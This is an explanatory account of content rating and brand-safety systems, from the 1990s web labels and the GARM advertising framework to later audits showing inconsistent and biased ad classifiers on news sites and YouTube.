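Browsers could be set to block unrated pages, so a group of publishers called the Internet Content Coalition proposed a fifth label, for news. A news site could use it instead of grading its stories, and parents could allow all such sites or none. RSAC agreed and asked the coalition to define a news site. RSAC's director, Stephen Balkam, said the label would go to "legitimate, objective news" but not to magazines of analysis and opinion such as *Salon* and *Slate*, and that he would certainly turn down a publication called the *Nazi News*.

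Many journalists thought this amounted to licensing the press. Time Inc. refused to take part, and others objected to large media companies deciding whether small activist publications were news. On August 28, 1997, representatives of about 25 news organisations voted almost unanimously to drop the label and oppose ratings for news sites. The *Wall Street Journal* had removed its labels by the next day. *RSAC shelves news rating* (Clark and Macavinta, 1997) reported less than two weeks later that RSAC had put the plan on hold.

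The journalists had a strong case against having a committee define news, but winning did not solve the parents' problem. Martin pointed to studies finding that real violence in the news disturbs children more than fantasy violence does. A system meant to protect children therefore had some reason to include news, even though its grades described news badly.

### Why critics feared voluntary labels

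The Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's ban on indecent material in *Reno v. ACLU* on June 26, 1997. The challengers had relied heavily on the argument that parents could block pages with filtering software and so had less need of a criminal law. Three weeks later, President Clinton held a meeting at the White House and urged every website to rate itself.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had won the case, attacked the alternative in its August 1997 paper *Fahrenheit 451.2*, which described how voluntary labels could become compulsory. First, every browser would support PICS, and one or two rating systems would dominate. Browsers would then block unrated pages by default, and search engines would stop listing them. Finally, governments would require ratings and make misrating a crime.

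Some of these steps already had supporters. The president of the search engine Lycos had challenged its competitors to exclude unrated sites, and Senator Patty Murray had proposed penalties for site owners who misrated their sites. Microsoft had told website owners that for ratings to be useful, a browser "must deny access to sites that are unrated". The law professor Lawrence Lessig told Lasica, in *The Censor Police*, that "PICS is the devil". He objected that an employer, an internet provider or a national government could run the same filter as a parent, without the reader knowing.

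Defenders of PICS replied that labels were optional and that blocking stayed off until a parent turned it on. This answered the objection to the 1997 labels, but not the ACLU's prediction about what governments would do once the system was in place. The ACLU cited Kiyoshi Kuromiya, who ran a website with explicit advice on safer sex, partly for teenagers. Filters would block the site along with pornography if he rated it honestly, and could block it as unlabeled if he didn't rate it.

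The predicted sequence stalled early because too few owners labeled their sites. By October 1997, about 43,000 of more than a million websites, or roughly 4 percent, had RSACi labels. Parents would have lost most of the web if they blocked unlabeled sites and gained little protection if they allowed them. Either way, most owners had no strong reason to label their pages.

Labelling pages also took a lot of work. A non-profit site called Art on the Net had more than 26,000 pages to review, and an internet expert testified in another ACLU case that he had given up trying to label his newsletter after several hours. Weinberg expected large commercial sites to rate themselves to reach the biggest possible audience, but he did not expect a student with a home page to bother. According to RSAC, the number of labelled sites had grown past 75,000 by June 1998, and a successor organisation relaunched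 the idea in 2001 with the support of AOL, MSN and Yahoo. The World Wide Web Consortium no longer maintains PICS.

### Ratings in the market for advertising slots

David Talbot, the editor of *Salon*, had another worry in 1997. He told Lasica that advertisers might refuse to appear on sites like his if those sites began to get "R ratings". The advertising industry later built audience ratings into its software, but it did not need website owners to adopt RSACi to do so.

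Much online advertising is sold by automated auction. When someone opens a page or starts a video, an exchange sends a description of the available slot to advertisers' software, which decides within a fraction of a second whether to bid. OpenRTB, a standard from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), sets the format of that description, and two of its fields concern ratings.

The first field, "contentrating", holds text. Criteo's *Content Object* and TripleLift's *Content Object*, two advertising companies' instructions for using the standard, both describe it as "Content rating (e.g., MPAA)", referring to the film association. This link to film ratings is documented, because the field can carry an actual film rating. If a streaming service sends "PG-13" with a slot before a film, the advertiser's software receives the rating chosen by the parents who watched the film, but an ordinary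 web page has no such rating to send.

The second field, "qagmediarating", holds one of three numbers: 1 for all audiences, 2 for everyone over 12 and 3 for mature audiences. Its name comes from the IAB's "Quality Assurance Guidelines", which have a section in IAB's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.3* (2015). The corresponding section in IAB's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.4* (2016) refers to "Inventory Quality Guidelines". Docs.rs' *openrtb2 0.3.0*, a programmer's version of the standard, attributes the three levels to those guidelines and does not mention film. "Over 12" begins at the same age as PG-13, but this doesn't show copying, because dividing an audience into children, teenagers and adults is an obvious choice.

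Either field can reduce a page or video to a single value, a feature of film ratings that RSACi's designers had disliked. An advertiser who receives a 3 cannot tell whether the content is violent, sexual or full of swearing.

### Google's digital content labels

Google's borrowing from film ratings is the clearest. Publishers who sell video and audio slots through its system can send a rating with each slot, and Google's *View supported video and audio for publisher provided signals (Beta)* tells them how to convert ratings they already have:

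| Google's value | Film | Television | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | TV-Y, TV-Y7, TV-G | E |
| PG | PG | TV-PG | E10+ |
| Teen | PG-13 | TV-14 | T |
| Mature | R, NC-17 | TV-MA | M, A |

The television column also has roots in film. Jack Valenti, who ran the film association, led the group that designed the American television ratings, and Martin complained that they mirrored the film system. Filmmakers cut scenes to get an R instead of an NC-17, but Google's conversion puts both ratings under one value, so an advertiser who relies on it can't tell them apart.

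Google took the names and order of its ratings from film, but many of its criteria come from elsewhere. Its Teen level includes cosmetics, medical treatments, food and "sensitive social topics", none of which would get a film a PG-13. Publishers choose the rating themselves, and Google may take action against their accounts if they deliberately choose a wrong one. Google recommends PG for live sport without a rating, so a match can be rated before anyone has seen it.

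Google also rates content itself, using digital content labels with the same four descriptions: DL-G for general audiences, DL-PG for most audiences with parental guidance, DL-T for teenagers and older, and DL-MA for mature audiences. Google's *Brand Controls and verification* compares them to "movie ratings, such as PG, PG-13, and R". The labels are assigned by a classifier, which Google says examines "hundreds of aspects" of a site, including its construction and quality, and updates the results monthly. Advertisers can refuse to bid on slots alongside content with any of these labels. Google's instructions to advertisers explain how to exclude a label but not how a page's owner could contest one.

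The labels' purpose is also less clear than a film rating's. Google's *About content suitability* defines them by the maturity of the content, but its guidance for its ad-buying tool, Display & Video 360, calls the same labels levels of "brand safeness". A page about a massacre may be suitable for a 15-year-old studying history and unwelcome to an airline, and one label cannot express both judgments. Google also offered advertisers a separate list of sensitive topics, such as weapons, religion and tragedy, so they could avoid a subject whatever the page's label.

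Google has been retiring the labels. It stopped applying them to advertisements on YouTube in September 2024, and its *Announced Deprecations* set October 1, 2026, as the date when Display & Video 360 advertisers could no longer exclude particular labels. According to PPC Land's *DV360 halts legacy video line items on October 26*, the replacements are three broad settings (Maximum, Moderate and Limited) and ten content themes. The one exception is that advertisers can still exclude content that has not yet been rated.

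## The advertising industry's shared standard, 2017 to 2024

Automated auctions let companies advertise on thousands of pages and videos that nobody on their staff had looked at. In 2017 the journalist Alexi Mostrous revealed that prestigious brands were paying for slots beside terrorist propaganda and sexual material, including on YouTube. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and other large companies stopped advertising on YouTube and demanded control over adjacency, the placing of an advertisement next to, before or within a piece of content. Procter & Gamble did not return for a year.

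YouTube responded with rules that affected all its creators. Hill (2025), in *Stop hate for profit*, describes tighter keyword blocking and stricter requirements for channels seeking a share of advertising income. YouTube also began checking every ad-eligible video and sorted the acceptable ones into "limited", "standard" and "expanded" inventories, so advertisers could choose how much risk to take. The episode became known as the "adpocalypse" because of its effect on creators' earnings.

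Until 2018, advertising agencies, which buy ad slots for brands, competed partly on their own methods of avoiding bad placements. That year their American trade association formed an Advertiser Protection Bureau, through which the largest agencies agreed on a common brand-safety floor.

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. New Zealand's advertisers boycotted the site and persuaded the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) to call on brands everywhere to hold social media companies to account. Later that year the WFA founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which wrote a worldwide version of the standard. GARM's members included advertisers, agencies and some of the platforms the standard was meant to judge, among them Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

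### Eleven categories and four levels

GARM published its framework in September 2020, after ten months of work and consultation with non-governmental organisations. The framework had eleven categories: sexual content; arms and ammunition; crime and human rights violations; death, injury and military conflict; online piracy; hate speech; obscenity and profanity; drugs, tobacco and alcohol; spam and malware; terrorism; and "debated sensitive social issues". GARM listed self-harm as an example of a human rights violation, beside slavery and cruelty to animals, rather than giving it its own category.

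Two of the categories show how the floor and the three levels of risk worked:

| | Death, injury or military conflict | Debated sensitive social issue |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Inciting violence; murder or wilful injury; graphic depictions of wilful harm; provoking military aggression; live footage or photographs of military action or war crimes | Irresponsible, harmful treatment that demeans a group or stirs up more conflict |
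| High risk | Depicting death or injury; insensitive treatment of war or atrocities; military scenes that glamorise harm | Depicting or discussing an issue in a negative or partisan context |
| Medium risk | Drama; breaking news and opinion pieces | Drama; breaking news and opinion pieces about partisan advocacy |
| Low risk | Educational, informative or scientific treatment; news features | Educational, informative or scientific treatment; news features |

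The standard would rate content about the same wartime massacre differently depending on how the speaker treats it. A history lecture would be low risk, a feature film medium risk, and a video that made the killers look glamorous high risk. A video that called for another massacre would fall below the floor. RSACi, the web labels of the 1990s, instead graded how much blood a page showed, regardless of why.

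Because GARM graded content by how it treated a subject, it could spare a textbook that RSACi would have marked down, but its levels overlap badly. Breaking news about a war is medium risk, yet live footage of military action is below the floor, and the table makes no exception for journalists, so a news bulletin that used such footage would fit both. GARM wanted platforms to report special cases in the interest of "responsible speech and public interest", which left the platforms to resolve the contradiction. The wording also seems to rate real footage as riskier than fiction when it isn't news. A bystander's phone video of a fatal accident would count as depicting death and be high risk, while a film's staged accident would be medium.

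The category for debated issues has a more basic gap, because GARM did not name any issues. Whoever applied it had to decide which issues counted as debated before judging how content treated them. If abortion counts, a lecture on abortion law is low risk and a television drama about a woman seeking an abortion is medium risk. A campaigner's video arguing for either side is high risk because it is partisan, even if it is polite and accurate. Griffin (2023), in *From brand safety to suitability*, objects that the high-risk entry seems to cover much normal political debate.

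Neither film ratings nor RSACi had a comparable category. Such a category makes sense for a company that wants customers on both sides of an argument, but it is hard to defend as a type of harm, because an argument about abortion doesn't necessarily hurt anyone.

Griffin also found the framework formulaic, repeating the same phrases across topics. The repetition led to at least one mistake. The high-risk entry for spam and malware reads "Glamorization /Gratuitous depiction of Online Piracy", which is the entry for piracy. Somebody evidently copied the row and forgot to change the last two words. If the same mistake had appeared in another organisation's taxonomy, it would have been good evidence of copying.

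### The addition of misinformation

GARM began work on a twelfth category, misinformation, in June 2021 and published it in June 2022. GARM defined misinformation as content that is provably false or deliberately deceptive and is "directly connected to user or societal harm". The category drew on members' policies and on GARM's work with the European Commission, which was revising a voluntary code against disinformation.

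That definition is narrower than most of the others, since it covers only content that is false or meant to mislead and is also directly linked to harm. It is also harder to apply, because a rater can see blood or hear a swear word in a video but has to look outside the video to find out whether a claim is false. GARM did not specify who should check.

The levels above the floor followed the usual pattern, with odd results. "Gratuitous depiction of misinformation" was high risk, though it is hard to picture a gratuitous depiction of a false claim. News features that identified a misinformation campaign as such were low risk, so a journalist exposing a hoax would in principle keep most advertisers.

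### How the standard reached platforms

Advertisers' preferences about what appears next to their ads can affect what people can post, though they don't have to. Griffin read the policies of Meta, YouTube and TikTok alongside earlier research and identified four ways this happens.

The bluntest measure is to ban some content for everyone, which platforms do partly so that advertisers will not appear beside it, and they tell advertisers so. Meta claimed that Facebook's content rules uniformly matched or exceeded GARM's floor, which would mean that nothing the industry considered unfit for advertising could stay on Facebook. If that were true, Facebook would have had to ban photographs of military action, which news organisations routinely post there. Meta probably meant that its categories corresponded to GARM's, but it was still using a standard for placing advertisements to promote its limits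 on what people could say.

Demonetisation leaves content online but withdraws its advertising income. YouTube has long shared that income with creators, so they lose money directly. Griffin quotes a YouTube policy under which "content discussing terrorism or sensitive current events like war, death, or tragedy" would always lose its advertisements. GARM's standard was milder, since it rated breaking news about the same subjects as medium risk. Meta's policy listed only what "may" affect creators' income, and Griffin argues that such vague rules encourage people to censor themselves.

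The third mechanism, settings for individual advertisers, most resembles free choice. Meta and TikTok followed YouTube in offering three inventories, and both hired Zefr, a firm that built its classification of content on GARM's framework. Advertisers can change the setting, but most start on the middle one, the standard inventory, by default, and Griffin expects that many never change it. If enough of them keep the default, a video outside the standard inventory loses nearly as much ad revenue as if the platform had demonetised it. Griffin's main argument is therefore that brand suitability was supposed to give each company its own standard, but in practice most got the same one.

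The evidence is weakest for the last mechanism, advertisers' influence on recommendations and design. A platform funded by advertising has a reason to promote videos that can carry ads. One YouTube creator's investigation found that demonetised videos were also recommended less often, but YouTube denied any connection, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Griffin's evidence throughout is mostly about policies and incentives, so it is stronger on how advertisers could shape what people see than on how much they did.

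Griffin reports that Zefr built a dataset of examples for GARM's categories and promoted it as future industry-standard training data for classifiers. Anyone who trained a classifier on it would also adopt GARM's judgments. Advertising standards could have reached AI filters this way, but Griffin does not name any developer of a chatbot or image generator that used the dataset.

### What "99% brand safe" measures

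YouTube advertises that it is "99% brand safe" by GARM's floor. The number comes from what Google calls the advertiser safety error rate:

error rate = advertising impressions on unsafe videos ÷ all advertising impressions

An impression is one showing of one advertisement. Five days a week, Google draws 1,000 impressions at random, and trained raters review the video each ad ran with and judge whether it was safe. Google then averages 60 daily samples, or 60,000 impressions, because a rate just under 1 percent yields only nine or ten unsafe impressions a day, and a count that small varies a lot by chance.

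Google does not publish the exact rate, but it gives a margin of error of 5 to 10 percent of the measured value. A margin that narrow requires a rate of at least about 0.6 percent under the standard formula for a random sample of 60,000. If Google used that formula, roughly six to ten million of every billion advertisements ran on videos that its raters considered unsafe.

Popular videos dominate the sample because they show more advertisements. This weighting is reasonable for a company that wants to know where its money goes on average, but an average cannot rule out individual placements like the ones a journalist found, which caused the 2017 scandal. The figure also excludes short videos, YouTube on internet-connected televisions, and live streams, the format used to broadcast the Christchurch attack that led to GARM's founding.

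More important, the rate leaves out harmless videos that YouTube has wrongly stripped of advertisements, because a video without advertisements has no ad impressions to sample. YouTube could demonetise every documentary about war and the rate would stay the same or improve. Google also trains its classifiers on decisions by human raters and then has human raters grade the results, so a misjudgment that the raters share would be hard to detect. The rate is fairly good evidence that advertisers seldom pay for content below the floor, but it is not evidence of how much acceptable content loses its income, which researchers and journalists have measured separately.

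### The boycott of Facebook in 2020

After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, Facebook left up posts by President Trump that many people read as encouraging violence against protesters. Civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July, two months before GARM published its framework. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, issued demands to Facebook on hate speech, accountability and support for victims of harassment.

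About 1,100 advertisers joined the boycott of Facebook, some 200 of them major corporations. Facebook's revenue did not dip. The company had millions of advertisers, and Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, had said in 2019 that the hundred largest brought in less than 20 percent of its revenue. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, predicted that the companies would be back "soon enough". Some participants kept using other advertising tools linked to Facebook, and Procter & Gamble, whose withdrawal had hurt YouTube, did not take part.

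The campaign still claimed victory. Facebook created a senior post for civil rights, set up a team to study bias in its algorithms and promised an independent audit. It later banned Holocaust denial. Hill studied more than 100 documents and interviewed eight people from companies, activist groups and trade associations, and concluded that the boycott had added to the public criticism behind these changes. The evidence supports this modest claim, but Hill's method cannot separate the boycott's effect from that of the several other pressures on Facebook that summer.

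Hill also finds that Facebook used GARM to deflect the campaign's demands. In its replies, Facebook cited its membership of the alliance, which let it claim agreement with responsible advertisers without accepting what the activists asked for. Griffin reports that shortly after the boycott the big platforms agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the WFA's. The industry's definition therefore prevailed over the campaigners' wider programme.

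Hill adds that values such as opposition to racism did not appear in GARM's governing documents. This is slightly overstated, because GARM's floor excluded content that vilified or dehumanised people over race, religion, caste and many other characteristics. But the framework was a guide to when brands should withdraw, and it offered nothing to the people such content targeted, although the activists had asked Facebook to help victims and answer to them.

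### Collusion or free choice

An antitrust ruling in 1948 took away the Hollywood studios' main means of enforcing the Production Code, and GARM's members also faced antitrust trouble. In March 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, accused GARM and the WFA of coordinating efforts to "demonetize and eliminate disfavored content online", possibly in violation of antitrust law. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, a report by the committee's staff alleged that GARM had helped advertisers boycott Twitter, a podcast and certain news outlets. The WFA represents roughly 90 percent of the world's advertising spending, so a joint boycott by its members could do damage that no single company could.

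Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and many advertisers left over changes to its moderation. On August 6, 2024, X sued the WFA and several large companies, alleging that they had conspired through GARM to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. The WFA discontinued GARM two days later. According to *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024), the alliance could not afford to fight the case. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the charge was sound. Twitter had been a founding member of GARM, and X had rejoined before it sued, according to MediaPost's *House Judiciary Report Alleges GARM Colluded With Foreign Governments*.

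Advertisers answered that nobody is obliged to pay for a slot next to content they dislike. A dissenting congressional report, quoted in Techdirt's *Congressional Report Accuses Jordan, Musk Of Weaponizing Gov't To Silence Critics*, accused Jordan of undermining companies' "independent decisions" about where to advertise. GARM's critics could accept that a company may decide this alone, but they disputed whether decisions were still independent once competitors had agreed on the floor, a list of content that should carry no advertising. The three risk levels are easier to defend than the floor because they left the choice to each advertiser.

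Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit with prejudice on March 26, 2026, so X cannot file it again. A company that sues under antitrust law must show that a loss of competition harmed it, not just that it lost money. TechSpot reported that Boyle found X had not shown this kind of harm, for example by showing that rival social networks had measurably benefited. Another judge in the same court district had already dismissed a similar suit by the video site Rumble, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong place.

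X appealed, and the US Justice Department took its side in August 2026. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that Boyle used too narrow a test, because when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a firm they buy from, the harm falls on that firm, whether or not its rivals took part. If the appeal court agrees, X could have a valid injury without showing that another social network gained, but it would still have to prove that the advertisers had conspired. In November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other defendants asked the court not to revive the case, arguing that X had simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it.

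The WFA was no longer among them because it had settled with X in July, four months after winning in the lower court. It promised not to restart GARM or form "a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, argued instead in its complaint of April 15, 2026 that the injured parties were the agencies' own clients. The FTC and eight states alleged that WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had agreed with their main rivals to stop competing on brand safety, first through the Advertiser Protection Bureau and then through GARM, and that advertisers had therefore lost the chance to shop around for a better standard. The FTC also objected to the floor's effect on politics, alleging that firms such as NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had used the misinformation category to push for the demonetisation of disfavoured views.

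The FTC has good evidence that the agencies meant to act together. Proskauer, a law firm that analysed the case, quotes an executive of the agencies' association saying that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". Other messages called for the agencies to "speak as a single entity". No court has tried the separate questions of whether clients got worse service as a result or publishers lost income because of their politics, because the agencies settled on the day of the complaint without admitting wrongdoing.

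The settlements last ten years. They bar the agencies from agreeing with one another to restrict ad purchases from publishers over news or political commentary. They also forbid exclusion lists based on political viewpoint (including opinions about what counts as misinformation) or on outside standards of journalism or diversity. An advertiser may still order such a list for itself, which is the choice advertisers had said they were defending, but its agency may not offer the list to another client.

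Omnicom and IPG had accepted similar terms in September 2025 as a condition of their merger, and the FTC settled with Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, in June 2026. NewsGuard has challenged the merger condition under the First Amendment. Its lawyer told an appeal court in October that the amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The advertisers' self-regulation gave the government a reason to intervene, the outcome Hollywood's studios had regulated themselves to avoid.

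## How brand-safety tools classified news and creators' videos

GARM's standard described its categories, but someone still had to decide which ones applied to each of the millions of pages and videos that carry advertisements. For news sites, advertisers could buy these classifications from vendors such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Oracle. On YouTube, Google's own software classified much of the content.

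### How a rating stops a bid

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about advances in breast cancer research. A vendor's software collects the headline and text, then uses language models and fixed rules to assign the article a risk level in each of the vendor's categories. The vendor stores the result. When a reader opens the page and the auction for its advertising slots begins, the vendor shares the result with the software that bids on an advertiser's behalf. If the vendor has mistaken the word "breast" for a sign of adult content, and the advertiser has chosen to avoid such content, that software does not bid, so the newspaper loses a potential buyer and the advertiser misses a reader it might have wanted to reach.

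Advertisers can also use a keyword list to exclude any page that contains a forbidden word, whatever the page is about. They can add a check after the auction that blocks an advertisement even though it has won its slot. BuzzFeed reported that IAS blocked a single brand's advertisements more than 35 million times in March 2020, according to *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*, an audit by the advertising research firm Adalytics.

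Companies normally exchange these ratings between their servers, where outsiders cannot see them. But some publishers request ratings of their own pages and pass them to Google's advertising system through the reader's browser, where a researcher who opens the page can read them.

### Three vendors' ratings of the same news

Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected advertising data from 4,352 articles on 51 popular English-language news domains. They found ratings for 3,219 articles, and at least one vendor had marked 1,416 of those, or 43.99 percent, as unsafe. The share was 52 percent on general news sites and 33 percent on sites devoted to one subject, such as business or cars.

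"Unsafe" is very broad here. IAS doesn't usually give an article an overall verdict, so Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any of 29 categories, which include politics and pop culture. DoubleVerify's 17 categories include celebrity gossip. Few advertisers would want to avoid all of these, so most would have avoided less than 43.99 percent, which is roughly what an extremely cautious advertiser would have avoided by heeding every vendor.

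The vendors also disagreed often. On the 583 articles that exactly two vendors rated, their verdicts conflicted 22.98 percent of the time. All three vendors rated 89 articles and disagreed on 37 of them (41.57 percent). The second figure is weaker evidence about news in general, because all 89 articles came from Forbes and three raters have more chances to disagree than two.

Some agreement happens by luck, especially when most articles are safe. To correct for this, Smith and colleagues calculated a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

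α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and random ratings score about 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The three vendors' ratings of the Forbes articles scored 0.35, and no pair of vendors scored above 0.53 for overall safety.

Part of this disagreement arises because the vendors have different lists of categories. Comparing one category at a time removes most of that problem, but the vendors still differed:

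| Category | Vendors compared | Disagreements among articles that at least one vendor flagged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | IAS, Oracle | 27 of 31 (87%) | 0.19 |
| Violence | IAS, DoubleVerify | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0.31 |
| Crime | IAS, Oracle | 37 of 61 (61%) | 0.50 |
| Death or injury | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 24 of 42 (57%) | 0.56 |
| Terrorism | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0.73 |

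The percentages look worse than the alphas partly because they leave out the many articles that neither vendor flagged. Even so, IAS and Oracle agreed on only four cases of hate speech. A death is fairly easy to recognise in a news report, but vendors may differ on whether a report about a racist attack counts as hate speech, since it describes hatred without expressing it.

Some ratings were clearly wrong. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung's phones as high risk for drugs. Oracle linked a *New Yorker* article on black identity to crime. DoubleVerify did not flag death or injury in a report on the explosion of Hezbollah's pagers, although the report gave a toll of nine dead and 2,750 injured.

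IAS also contradicted itself. It had one category called "Adult" and another called "Sexual Content", but of the 179 articles it flagged in at least one of them, it flagged 155 in only one. This was probably because IAS was running two taxonomies side by side. One was a short list with headings such as "Adult", "Drugs" and "Violence". The other had eleven categories that matched GARM's original eleven one for one, including "Sensitive Social Issues" and "Death, Injury or Military Conflict". IAS seems to have added the industry's shared standard without replacing its own list.

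The lack of a common standard since GARM closed in August 2024 may have contributed to the inconsistencies, as Smith and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the main explanation. The pagers exploded in September 2024, so at least some of the ratings date from soon after the closure, when the vendors had already had four years to apply GARM's categories. The study's most important limit is that nobody has a set of news articles with agreed correct ratings, so it can show that vendors disagree, but usually not which of them is wrong. It also covers only publishers that chose to collect ratings, and their articles may not be typical.

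### YouTube titles with the word "gay"

YouTube's creators could not see its ratings in a browser, so some of them ran experiments. In 2019 the commentary channel Nerd City and two collaborators tested 15,296 words and phrases by using them as titles for otherwise empty videos, each about two seconds long, and recording which ones YouTube demonetised. YouTube consistently demonetised "gay", according to Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency* (2019), but "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" and "queer" usually kept their advertisements. Schroeder reported in *YouTubers expose how keywords like 'gay' and 'lesbian' lead to demonetization* that YouTube did not demonetise "straight" or "heterosexual". Other results looked arbitrary. YouTube always demonetised "abortion" but never "abortions", and it demonetised "Colorado" but not some homophobic insults.

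In a smaller but more informative test, the group wrote 100 titles with LGBTQ content, such as "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married", and The Independent reported that YouTube demonetised 33 percent of them. When the testers replaced "gay" with "happy" or "lesbian" with "friend", the advertisements always came back. Since nothing else had changed, the words were almost certainly responsible. But the videos were empty, so the classifier had only the titles to judge, and YouTube might have accepted the same titles on videos with harmless pictures and speech. The test is therefore poor evidence of how much income creators lost.

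YouTube told Tubefilter that it had no list of LGBTQ words that trigger demonetisation. It said it checked each new classifier for bias by comparing samples of LGBTQ creators' videos with videos from the whole site. Google concedes that its systems "don't always get it right" and lets creators ask for human review.

YouTube's denial and the testers' results can both be true. Sealow, one of the testers, suggested that the classifier had learned from human reviewers' decisions. Reviewers had demonetised some gay creators for talking frankly about sex, and other people for attacking gay people. A classifier trained on both kinds of decision could learn to treat the word "gay" as a warning sign even if nobody had put it on a list.

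### A safety score for creators

*Influencer management tools* (Bishop, 2021) describes a month of access to Peg, a British service that scored online creators for brands looking to hire them. Peg's safety score, out of 100, combined a creator's language, the balance of likes and dislikes on their videos, and the tone of their press coverage. To rate language, Peg's software searched titles, tags and speech for a list of "Naughty Words", which it coloured green, orange or red by severity.

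The green group of "Naughty Words" included "queer" and "damn", so Tyler Oakley's series *Stories of Queer Resilience* counted against him. The red group included both racist slurs and "fuck", much as RSACi's language scale had combined them in the 1990s.

Word counts also left out who said the words and why. KSI, a black British video-maker, and PewDiePie, a white one, both scored 3 for family-friendly language, though KSI's count included a comic rap in which his mother used the N-word and PewDiePie's included eight uses of racist slurs.

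Peg's score for likes and dislikes was arguably worse, because it could penalise the target of a mob and reward someone whose fans did not mind slurs. PewDiePie got 9 out of 10 because his viewers kept liking his videos, although his use of anti-Semitic language had been widely reported. A beauty influencer whom thousands of strangers had mocked over a mouthwash advertisement fell into Peg's "Backlash Zone".

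Creators ordinarily could not see or correct these scores. Bishop studied one tool and could not inspect its formula, so the article shows what Peg counted as risky but not how much work anyone lost because of its scores.

### Black Lives Matter in Google's advertising tool

Google's advertising system also lets a company enter a phrase and get suggestions for YouTube videos and channels to advertise on. For The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021), reporters tried 62 phrases about social and racial justice, taken from suggestions by four advocacy groups. Google blocked about a third of the phrases, including "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power". It accepted "White lives matter" and offered more than 100 million videos and channels for "White power", though these included news and criticism of racism as well as racist videos. It also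 blocked "Muslim fashion" but accepted "Christian fashion". The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) describes an earlier test in which Google accepted more than two-thirds of a list of hate phrases.

After the reporters shared their findings, Google blocked the racist phrases they had pointed out. But it also blocked more of the social-justice list, including "Black excellence" and "antiracism", bringing the share blocked to over 80 percent. It made its treatment of religions equal by blocking "fashion" for Christians, Jews and Buddhists as well. It also made newly blocked phrases return the same response as gibberish, so nobody could reliably repeat the test.

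YouTube replied in a blog post, *In the news*, that the tool "has no impact on which content can or cannot monetize". Videos about Black Lives Matter could still earn money, and YouTube said it sometimes blocked harmless terms to prevent abuse, for example by creators who wanted to advertise an opposing view on someone else's channel. It also denied that any of the hateful videos had been eligible for advertisements.

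YouTube was right that blocking a search is different from demonetising a video, since ads from companies that had not asked for the subject could still appear beside the video. But this distinction was less help to companies that wanted to advertise beside videos on the subject, because Google had decided for them what was suitable. A marketing manager at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which publicly supported the movement, told The Markup that the block "handcuffs us".

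### The blocking of pandemic news

Keyword lists reduced news publishers' ad revenue in early 2020. "Coronavirus" rose from eighth place in January to second in February, behind "Trump", among the words that advertisers blocked on news sites, according to IAS data in Digiday's *Coronavirus climbs up keyword block lists, squeezing news publishers' programmatic revenues*. A list like this blocks ads on advice about washing hands as well as on a report from a morgue. YouTube had also announced that it would demonetise videos about the virus until further notice. A congressional letter to the advertising agencies' association, published by the Office of Rep. Schiff, warned that publishers could not turn their record traffic into income if advertisers blocked the words "coronavirus" and "pandemic".

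The cost of keyword blocking to news publishers is uncertain. Unruly's *Why, Now More Than Ever, Keyword Blocking Needs Fixing* cites a prediction that American news sites would lose $1.3 billion to coronavirus blocking between February and June. CHEQ (2020), which sells a rival to keyword lists, commissioned the study behind that prediction. In a Digiday survey of 127 publishing executives, 43 percent called the blocking a problem and a quarter said it had not been one. Advertisers were also pausing or cancelling whole campaigns, and IAB's *Coronavirus* (2020) found that news publishers suffered most from this, so they would have lost some of the money even without keyword lists.

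Integral Ad Science (IAS) carried out much of this blocking, but the advertisers chose the keywords. IAS advises its customers to revise their keyword lists regularly instead of letting them grow, and says that blocking by category is "sufficient" to keep advertisements away from undesirable content. That claim seems optimistic, since Smith and colleagues found in their audit that vendors' category ratings were often inconsistent too.

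### Advertisements that got through

The same tools also missed pages that almost no advertiser would accept. Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* began with a multinational company whose agency and vendor had told it that its campaigns were 100 percent safe. Adalytics found the company's ads on pornographic pages, then searched similar pages for other brands. It found ads for Procter & Gamble, Microsoft, Disney and many others on Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by users. One page repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. An Ikea ad appeared on a page whose title called for the lynching of black people, and the ad's code contained a reference to DoubleVerify's brand-safety service.

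Many of the advertisements contained code from DoubleVerify or IAS, but this does not prove that either company's classifier had approved the page, because vendors also supply code that detects fraud or measures whether people can see an advertisement. Several brands did confirm that they were paying for brand-safety checks. Adalytics did not estimate how common such placements were, and some of its examples, though not the lynching page, were informative articles that GARM's standard might have rated as low risk.

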